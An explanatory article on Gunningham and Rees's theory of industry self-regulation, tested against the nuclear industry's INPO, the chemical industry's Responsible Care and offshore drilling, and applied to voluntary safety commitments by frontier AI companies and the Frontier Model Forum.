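# Gunningham and Rees on industry self-regulation, applied to voluntary frontier AI commitments

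## What did Gunningham and Rees argue about industry self-regulation?

In industry self-regulation, an industry's own body, rather than a government or a single company, sets and enforces rules for the industry's firms. Medieval guilds worked this way, as did the New York Stock Exchange before the United States had a federal securities regulator. Doctors and lawyers in many countries still handle much of their own discipline. People have long disputed whether such bodies protect anyone besides their members.

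In *Industry self-regulation*, published in the journal *Law & Policy*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that an industry can sometimes control its own members effectively and efficiently, and asked what conditions this requires. Each came to this view by studying a particular industry. Neil Gunningham, a law professor at the Australian National University, had studied chemical makers, and in *Policing Pollution* (1994) he found collective action problems and other weaknesses in Responsible Care, their safety and pollution programme. Joseph Rees had written *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators began to police one another after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The book's title sums up the idea both men shared, that every operator's future depended on the conduct of the worst one.

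The question has come up again with frontier AI, whose leading companies have made safety promises that no law required at the time. Writers on AI seldom cite the 1997 article, but some draw lessons from the same industries or arrive at similar conditions independently.

### What counts as self-regulation

Gunningham and Rees define industry self-regulation as a process in which an industry-level organization, as opposed to a government or a firm, sets and enforces rules and standards for its members' conduct. Omarova (2011) adopts this definition in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law-review article that applies their argument to banking, and explains that it excludes companies' internal compliance departments, however strict, and trade associations that mainly lobby. Self-regulation in this sense is compatible with a good deal of government regulation, so it is not the same as deregulation.

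Gunningham and Rees also distinguish self-regulation by its purpose. Economic self-regulation benefits firms directly, while social self-regulation is meant to protect the environment, workers or customers from harm. Omarova gives an example of the economic kind in derivatives dealers, who wrote standard contracts through their trade association because these made trading cheaper. Social self-regulation is much harder to sustain, since firms pay for it and much of the benefit goes to other people.

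Gunningham and Rees also describe a continuum of state involvement. Voluntary self-regulation, which no government has ordered, is at one end. Further along, the state requires an industry to regulate itself. Where this is "full", an industry body both writes and enforces the rules; where it is "partial", the industry does only some of the work, such as writing rules that officials enforce. American stockbroking is well towards the state's end. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, polices brokers under such close supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission that Omarova calls it and the stock exchanges quasi-governmental in effect. Darren Sinclair, writing in the same issue of the journal, complained in *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control* (1997) that the debate had been limited to the two poles when most of the workable options lie between them.

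### The case against, and the free rider

Gunningham and Rees thought that economists had largely ignored self-regulation because they study the behaviour of individuals and have little to say about groups. They thought mainstream regulatory theorists had considered self-regulation but "prematurely discounted" it.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist whom Omarova quotes, wrote in 1993 that self-regulation is frequently an attempt to pass off an irresponsible industry as a responsible one, and that it sometimes gives a government an excuse for not doing its job. He objected to schemes with no backing rather than to self-regulation itself. In 1982 he had proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which companies police themselves and the state backs the rules.

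The economic objection does not depend on bad faith. A free rider is a firm that benefits from the industry's good reputation without bearing the cost of earning it. A few invented numbers illustrate why even an honest manager might choose to free ride.

Suppose the public cannot tell ten firms apart, so an accident at any one of them costs each firm 100 in lost business and new restrictions. Each firm can pay 8 for a precaution that cuts its own chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. This saves each of the ten firms an average of 2, or 20 in total, but the firm that pays for it loses 6 overall. If all ten take the precaution, each pays 8 and gains 20, ending up 12 better off than if none had. But if only nine take it, the tenth gains 18 and pays nothing. Every manager can work this out, and if they all act on it, no firm takes the precaution.

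A penalty changes the sum. If the industry body always catches a firm that skips the precaution, any penalty above 6 makes compliance the cheaper course. If it catches only half the violations, the penalty has to exceed 12. If it catches one in ten, 60. In general the condition is

*q* × *F* > *c* − *b*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty, *c* the cost of the precaution and *b* what the precaution is worth to the firm that takes it. Gunningham's study of the chemical industry had reached the same point without the algebra. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an official summary of that study, puts the classic remedy as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on": the willing majority may go on complying only if somebody forces the code on the minority who would otherwise ride free.

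Frontier AI could face the same problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, though Trout reaches this conclusion through the economics of insurance.

Gunningham and Rees use the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, as one example of how a group of competitors can restrain its members. Unrestrained fishing in their inshore waters had led to fights, some of them violent, and rising costs. The fishermen responded by drawing up a list of who could fish, naming the usable spots and rotating through them. This is an easier case than a chemical plant, though, because the fishermen who caused the problem also suffered from it, whereas a gas leak mostly hurts people outside the industry association.

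### Five vantage points

Gunningham and Rees examine self-regulation from five angles, which they call closely related yet distinct. These angles cover, in effect, the factors that the arithmetic above holds fixed.

Gunningham and Rees begin with mediating institutions, a term social theorists use for bodies that stand between the individual and the state, such as churches and unions. An industry association can occupy the same position between a firm and its government. Competitors can use it to work out what the public may fairly expect of them and to turn the answer into rules for everyone. Gunningham and Rees therefore treat self-regulation as a "normative institution" and ask how far it can bring members' behaviour into line with wider social values. It may not do this at all, since an association can just as easily press the industry's wishes on government without conveying the public's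 expectations to its members. Their central question is when an association produces self-serving standards and when it becomes a real moral constraint on business.

Gunningham and Rees use "industrial morality" to name what a successful industry association produces: a set of principles and practices, common to the industry, that defines right conduct and publicly commits the firms to some restraint. Omarova reads them as holding that firms need such shared norms to resist opportunism, and that arguing the norms out already helps to create a sense of common fate. In the illustration, a manager who would be ashamed to face the other nine after skipping the precaution will comply without any fine if the shame outweighs 6. But this works only if firms see one another as being in the same business and have a reputation to lose. Gunningham (1998), in *Environmental Management Systems and Community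 Participation*, describes how unevenly this holds among chemical companies. The big multinationals are acutely vulnerable to public shaming, while the many small manufacturers and distributors, many of them unsophisticated and some barely profitable, respond to quite different pressures. Production processes also vary so much that it is difficult to write a single standard for the whole sector.

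The third vantage point, institutionalizing responsibility, concerns the routines that make a commitment part of ordinary work, since norms fade unless somebody's job depends on them. Omarova borrows the phrase for the main purpose of the self-regulation she would like to see in finance. The routines in Rees's nuclear research are plant inspections, peer reviews, and channels for sharing information. According to Omarova, the industry's new morality grew gradually out of these routines rather than before them. The obvious way to fail is to have a code but not check compliance. In the illustration, raising the detection rate from one in ten to one in two lowers the necessary penalty from 60 to 12, which an association of competitors might conceivably impose on a member.

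Gunningham and Rees explain why firms would accept self-regulation by looking at how institutions respond to external pressure. An industry whose existence is in question, or that the public no longer sees as legitimate, has to make sense of its relationship to society. They think self-regulation probably has its best chance where an industry, or at least its leaders, believe that future prosperity and perhaps survival depend on some form of self-control, and they name nuclear power and chemicals as the best examples. The numerical example supports this view: if the loss that each firm suffers from an accident anywhere in the industry rises from 100 to 400, the precaution is worth 8 to the firm that takes it, exactly what it costs. Above 400, firms no longer gain by free riding. A threat to the survival of the whole industry can therefore deter free riding as a penalty would, so long as managers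 believe in the threat.

They may not believe in it, or not for long. Omarova points out that some industries have enough political and economic power to blunt public pressure. The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill was possibly a far more serious environmental disaster than the near-meltdown at Three Mile Island, yet Omarova, writing soon afterwards, saw no assurance that the oil industry would develop a new morality.

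Gunningham and Rees also consider the roles of the state and third parties. The shadow of the state is the credible prospect that government will step in if self-regulation fails, and they argue on page 391 of their article that the threat of direct government intervention often makes self-regulation more effective. Part of the reason is that an association has little power to punish its members. Its gravest penalty is usually expulsion, which deprives a firm only of the value of membership. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a firm in the illustration and the association catches half of all violations. A firm that skips the precaution then risks an average loss of 5 to save 6, so it will skip it. The additional deterrence has to come from outside the association. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, call this outside force the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and hold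 that even INPO, which they rank among the most effective schemes anywhere, could not have worked without it.

The threat of government intervention is less effective when firms can move abroad. Omarova suggests that operators of nuclear reactors and chemical plants took the threat seriously partly because relocating to another country would have been prohibitively expensive. Banks have less to fear because they can shift business between jurisdictions fairly easily.

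Third parties are outsiders who can monitor an industry and put pressure on it. Gunningham and Sinclair want government to empower both commercial third parties, such as insurers, banks, suppliers and customers, and non-commercial ones, such as environmental groups, as "surrogate regulators". An insurer can raise a premium, and a campaign can organize a boycott. Neither can do much without information, so Gunningham and Sinclair pair third-party pressure with compulsory disclosure, for example of a plant's toxic emissions. Chemical pollution is relatively easy to trace because it mostly comes out of an identifiable pipe or smokestack. Third-party pressure is weaker when outsiders cannot trace a harm to the firm that caused it, or cannot see it until much later.

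### The authors' reservations

Gunningham and Rees argue that industry self-regulation can work "at least in some contexts". They say its effectiveness varies enormously between industries, depending partly on the industry's social and economic setting and partly on the design of the scheme, so success in one industry does not by itself show that self-regulation will work in another.

Gunningham is blunter in his other writing from these years. With Sinclair, he says that self-regulation has low reliability when used in isolation and depends heavily on the size of the gap between the public and the private interest. That gap is a separate problem from free riding, and solving one does nothing for the other. Suppose that an accident in the ten-firm example also does 1,000 of damage to people outside the industry, which the firms don't have to pay for. A different precaution, costing 25 and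 again cutting the chance of an accident by 2 points, would be worth 20 to the industry and another 20 to everyone else. Society as a whole would gain from the precaution, but the industry would lose 5, so even an association with perfect norms, perfect monitoring and no free riders would rationally leave it out of the code.

### The argument as a set of conditions

Gunningham and Rees's argument implies six conditions, each of which can be checked against a real industry. The list is a reconstruction from the five vantage points and from works that cite the article, so the wording and numbering are not theirs.

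1. A collective interest in safety. Firms believe that an accident at one of them will hurt them all, badly enough to outweigh the savings from carelessness, and what hurts the public also hurts the industry.
2. Shared norms. Firms hold common standards of right conduct specific enough that one firm can tell when another has broken them, and they hold each other to them.
3. Monitoring and openness. Somebody other than the firm itself checks what it does, and enough of the result reaches outsiders for them to judge it.
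4. Sanctions. A firm that breaks the rules pays a cost, and the cost is large enough given how often violations come to light.
5. The shadow of the state. Government could step in if the scheme failed, the firms expect that it would, and they cannot easily escape by moving.
6. Third parties. Insurers, auditors, customers, neighbours, campaigners or journalists have both the means and the information to press the industry.

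The conditions can partly substitute for one another. Strong norms reduce the need for fines, and good monitoring makes small fines sufficient. The arithmetic can't determine in general how much weakness in one condition the others can offset, so that is a matter of judgement.

The argument can lead to the conclusion that an industry has too little reason to regulate itself. Omarova wanted financial firms to take collective responsibility for preventing crises, but compared banking with the nuclear and chemical industries and concluded that it had no meaningful incentive to do so. Firms' interests differed too much, the public did little to monitor them directly, and political pressure on them to guard against systemic risk was too weak. Above all, they expected the government to rescue them in a crisis, so they had little reason to think of themselves as sharing a fate. Omarova therefore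 proposed drastic remedies: taking deposit insurance and other public subsidies away from the firms that trade in complex risk, making those firms insure one another against the systemic risk they create, and backing the scheme with a credible threat that government would otherwise interfere with their business.

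## What happened in the nuclear and chemical industries?

The nuclear and chemical industries, Gunningham and Rees's two best examples, each set up a self-regulation programme after a disaster. American nuclear operators agreed to let inspectors from an industry body into every plant, and their plants now run far more reliably, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the inspections. American chemical companies assessed themselves for most of the 1990s, and a large study found no sign that members of their programme cut toxic emissions faster than other firms.

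### How INPO works

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 halted nuclear development in the United States. President Carter's panel of inquiry recommended that the industry create a body to raise its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The utilities fund it, and every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

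INPO mainly inspects plants. According to Gunningham, who relies on Rees's research, its teams spent two weeks at each plant about every eighteen months, then gave the operator a critical evaluation and a list of required improvements. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating that the public does not see, but the other operators soon learn who is doing badly.

The chief executives then put pressure on one another. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about INPO's evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants tell the others what they are doing about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but was less sure about its coal plants.

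The operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and a plant's INPO rating also influences what its insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The same article says that INPO, in its first fifteen years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular safety problems.

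INPO's last resort is to expel a company. This would hurt mainly because of how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, would respond. Gunningham thought the NRC would treat it as an invitation to "throw the book" at the company and perhaps take away its licence.

### Peach Bottom

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and presented INPO as a powerful force for change. But INPO's methods failed for years at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988, and Austin (1988), a senior company executive, forwarded it to the NRC.

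In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they put the plant in category 5, the lowest, and Pate wrote to him that standards there were "unacceptably low". Management reacted defensively, so Pate wrote again. In April 1986 INPO sent a team back to check on progress, and Pate met the two top executives privately about an error in handling the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. That autumn the rating rose to 4. NEIL also knew about the problems, because it had made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insurance and the company had agreed to this in November 1984. Pate mentions no action by NEIL in the years that followed.

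The NRC was also complaining by then. In June 1986 it criticized management's lack of involvement, and in November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern. Neither these complaints nor INPO's changed how the control room was run. Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, which the operators resented. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management without result and eventually went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency explained that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

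Operators had been sleeping on shift. People the company interviewed afterwards also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Even the shutdown did not immediately change management's attitude. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, who repeatedly objected that headquarters would not admit its share of the blame. In September 1987 INPO put the plant back in category 5. The next month the chief executive asked an INPO team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In a letter to the board, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it eighteen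 days later. He thought it raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management and told the NRC that the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business.

The NRC did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO's main weakness was the lack of a penalty that this management took seriously, since its monitoring had found the decline more than two years before the shutdown. The regulator's private complaints had also failed, and only an order that stopped the plant from earning money worked.

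### The evidence on nuclear performance

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. Claims Journal reported that by 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years. Running time is only a rough guide to safety, but if a reactor seldom stops unexpectedly, its equipment and operators probably seldom fail.

In 1998, MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect on US reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that they found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where its purpose was safety rather than efficiency. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A precaution that prevents a few of these shutdowns can pay for itself, which gives an operator much less reason to free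 ride.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator is a member, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained three decades of experience with their reactors. Either could have raised performance without INPO. Any model of INPO's effect therefore depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it, which no one can observe.

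Many of the people who praise INPO run it or belong to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, is an exception, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. That could be risky, because INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom had little effect without the NRC behind them, so weakening the NRC might eventually weaken INPO too.

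INPO is also having difficulty recruiting the newest companies. Of the nine companies in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question any cost that does not directly help their profits, and that they have not seen for themselves what INPO does for reliability. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, thought it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

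The start-ups have not broadly rejected INPO so far. Eleven reactor vendors had joined its supplier programme, seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements with it, and Oklo, another pilot company, hoped to join as early as 2026. Many of the start-ups have only designs on paper, and INPO developed around large conventional reactors. Still, when INPO was founded, every operator had just lived through Three Mile Island, an experience the start-ups do not share, though an accident at one of them would probably hurt the established operators as well.

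### Responsible Care and its codes

The chemical industry's programme began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop explain in *Responsible Care* (2004) that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the industry's reputation. Good conduct at Dow's own plants therefore did little to improve its image with most of the public.

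Canada's chemical producers' association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members would not sign it, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the association made the statement a condition of membership, and it later added detailed codes.

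The main American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Member companies had to accept ten principles and six codes covering community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means looking after a product's safety once it leaves the factory. The codes contained over 100 management practices but did not specify how much a firm had to reduce its pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

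Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

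Gunningham's 1994 report, based on research in Australia and, to a lesser extent, the United States, found similar weaknesses. The Australian association sent out self-assessment forms and followed up with companies that did not return them, but it did not verify the answers. Perhaps a majority of the industry's employees, including middle managers, had never heard of Responsible Care or barely knew what it involved. A separate Australian association of smaller manufacturers had withdrawn from the scheme, partly because of the cost and partly because members feared having to disclose commercial secrets.

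Gunningham also found a conflict of interest, because the associations that ran Responsible Care also lobbied for the industry. The Australian association promised openness under its community right-to-know code but resisted rules that would have given workers information about hazardous substances. An American regulator told Gunningham that Responsible Care was important but that the manufacturers' association was "absolutely the worst body to implement it". That association had examined INPO's model in some detail but had done nothing to adopt it.

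Gunningham saw some promise in product stewardship, because a large company can threaten to stop trading with a careless small one. Dow, for instance, audited new customers before supplying them with hazardous material. But nobody could put the same pressure on Dow. He therefore wanted the government to set minimum standards for every firm and let Responsible Care members decide how to meet them, subject to independent audits. Inspectors could then concentrate on the firms that had not joined. He accepted that the programme was still developing and could not be fully evaluated for some years.

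### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

King and Lenox had better data, from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these facilities, and 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, rising to 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large firms and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

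Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

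in standardized units. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by their size, and it improved when the score fell from one year to the next. The comparison between members and non-members adjusted for how dirty a firm was to start with, how polluting its branches of the industry were, its size, its public visibility and how far it specialized in chemicals.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 units a year. The difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, but with a standard error of 0.014 it is unlikely to be chance. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. That estimate was also negative, at −0.070, but its standard error was 0.040, so it was not statistically significant. This second comparison is a weak test because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, but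 it gives no sign that joining made a firm cleaner.

The results for total emissions were similar. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Members had also polluted more than comparable firms in 1990, as one would expect if some had joined to protect themselves with the programme's good reputation.

These results do not prove that Responsible Care slowed any firm's improvement. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Or the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them. Their models also explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Even allowing for these doubts, King and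 Lenox found no measurable environmental benefit from membership itself.

Nash adds in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that the study ended before most of the association's attempts to tighten the programme, and that it covered only toxic releases. It therefore cannot show whether members had fewer accidents or treated their neighbours better. Nash also describes Howard and colleagues' interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies. Some had done little more than write down their existing practices and others had rethought how they worked, but all 16 had begun to audit the firms that transported their chemicals.

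The association tightened its requirements in steps. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began telling a committee of its board which companies were lagging. From 1998 each member had to publish at least one performance goal. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and to circulate the list among them. Outside verification, available since 1994, was optional, and only about half the members had gone through it by July 2000. Verifiers checked whether a company had a plan for, say, a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had expelled nobody.

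Canada's chemical association was stricter. It introduced external verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave for neglecting its duties to the public. Its members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to Responsible Care, because the government had also introduced compulsory reporting, its own voluntary reduction programme and legal limits on some substances. The Canadian figures have no comparison group like King and Lenox's, so they cannot show how much Responsible Care contributed.

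### The two industries compared

The table compares INPO with the American version of Responsible Care as it stood in the 1990s.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Few, and every operator is a member | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members |
| Competition between them | Limited by government regulation | Open, with antitrust limits on joint penalties |
| Visibility of one firm's failure | High for an accident; ratings stay private | High for an accident; low for gradual pollution |
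| Inspection | Regular visits by INPO teams | Self-assessment, with optional verification from 1994 |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, insurance costs, threat of expulsion | Peer pressure; no expulsions |
| Regulator | The NRC can shut a plant | Environmental law applied, but no agency enforced the codes |

Nuclear power had the advantage in almost every row, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. King and Lenox thought sanctions probably mattered most, and suggested that informed outsiders may have to apply them.

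Chemical distributors handle many of the same products as the manufacturers, but their association did expel members. Nash reports that it ended three memberships in 1995, when companies refused to submit their environmental policies for review, and nine more after it made on-site audits by an outside firm compulsory in 1998. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Manufacturers were already auditing them under Responsible Care, each in its own way, and a single credible audit would save trouble and reassure the companies they did business with. So a trade association can enforce its rules without a regulator like the NRC, at least when its members' business depends on enforcement. Nash had no evidence on whether the stricter code reduced pollution.

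### The attempt to copy INPO offshore

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. Two INPO officials took part in a meeting of President Obama's commission of inquiry that August. The commission's final report called for a "self-policing entity like INPO" to supplement government regulation (quoted in Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for Britain's rail industry). The commission also recommended an independent federal safety agency and rules at least as strict as Norway's and Britain's, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

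Oil drilling was harder to organize. A nuclear utility runs its own plant, so INPO knows which chief executive to summon. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* explains that no single company does all the work of drilling. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the eleven workers who died, and Halliburton supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the well. The commission found that all three had made serious mistakes. A self-regulatory body that inspected only the oil companies would have missed much of the danger.

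The industry's existing association, the American Petroleum Institute, had the same conflict of interest that Gunningham had found in chemicals, because it both wrote technical standards and lobbied for the companies. In 1991 it asked the government to postpone a safety rule so that it could develop its own standard, and the government agreed. The guidance it published two years later did not cover drilling rigs, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, which recounts the commission's findings.

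The institute did not accept that the companies shared responsibility for the disaster either. Morris, the utility chairman, had said of nuclear operators that "we sink or swim together". The institute, by contrast, responded to the commission that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The institute was already developing its own deepwater safety programme, but the commission doubted that it was the right body to run it.

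## Do frontier AI companies have shared norms and sanctions?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made many of the same safety promises and have begun to write common technical standards. But no industry body inspects or penalizes them. When one of them has held back a model or let outsiders check its work, it has done so voluntarily.

### Comparisons with other industries

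Trout, one of the few writers on AI who cite Gunningham and Rees's article directly, argues that governments should make frontier developers insure against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products. The company did not fund the research but has a commercial interest in the subject.

Trout does not think a shared reputation matters much for everyday faults, because customers can find reviews and published error rates for each company's products. Trout sees free riding as a danger mainly with catastrophes, such as an "AI Three Mile Island".

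Trout also describes what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, a problem that would remain even if every developer were altruistic. Suppose ten well-meaning companies each judge separately whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The companies might reduce this chance by sharing information before any of them acts.

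The Frontier Model Forum, an association through which leading AI companies share safety practices, might be the beginning of an INPO for AI, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go. Competitors find it hard to trust one another, they disagree about the risks, and antitrust law limits what they can agree on. Trout's solution is compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual the developers own together, as nuclear operators own NEIL. Developers would vote for the mutual's board and so have a say in one another's conduct, and none could stay out. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

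The nuclear precedent is mixed. A conventional insurer covered the operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, but this did not prevent the accident. From 1975 federal law also required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant caused very large losses. Trout points out that the operators did not respond to this shared liability by forming a mutual or an effective self-regulatory body. They did so only after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much a mutual would achieve in an industry that had not yet had such an accident.

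Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and that the government provides a further tier of insurance above that.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary action. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that industry initiatives can play an important part in AI governance by using the companies' own expertise. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Forum, and two are for national regulators. However, they chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety.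 A comparison that included Responsible Care would probably have been less encouraging.

Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* arrives at some of the same conditions as the 1997 article without using it. Loke studied six attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology with little government involvement. One was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Such efforts were more likely when the danger was salient, the government seemed ready to step in, and the field was small. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals or big customers also helped. Among makers of synthetic DNA, for example, four companies had 80 per cent of the market, and large drug companies pressed manufacturers to screen their orders.

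Loke calls the ratings used to choose the cases highly subjective, and the factors explain why self-governance starts rather than whether it works. Frontier AI looks promising at least on size. Loke thinks the AI field as a whole may be too large to organize itself, but the groups trying to build the most general systems may be few enough to do so.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to label audio and images made by AI, report publicly on their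 models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made further commitments centred on frontier safety frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a rush of these frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each published one. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that several developers signed ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, in December 2026.

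The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assessed the 16 companies using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, then settled the rest with their colleagues.

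On average, companies satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had the least time to satisfy them.

Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them received these points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is too high to fit the individual company scores it reports. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent, although a company has good reason to advertise a reward that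 it wants people to claim.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, for example. A high score also does not prove that the promise changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Responsible Care's members did worse than this, but the result is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' conduct, because the Forum admits only companies that can show a record of work on safety. Some of the commitments also suit frontier developers better than companies that mostly build on other people's models.

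Several of the norms in the White House commitments, such as the promises to "advance privacy" and "protect children", are too vague for one company to tell when another has broken them. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the commitments, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Responsible Care's codes were similarly vague.

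### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum's *Membership* page sets a basic norm that a company must have processes for assessing the safety of its models, and must show that these "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The rules do not specify what test result should cause a delay.

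The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among its members about how much help with biology a model can give before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

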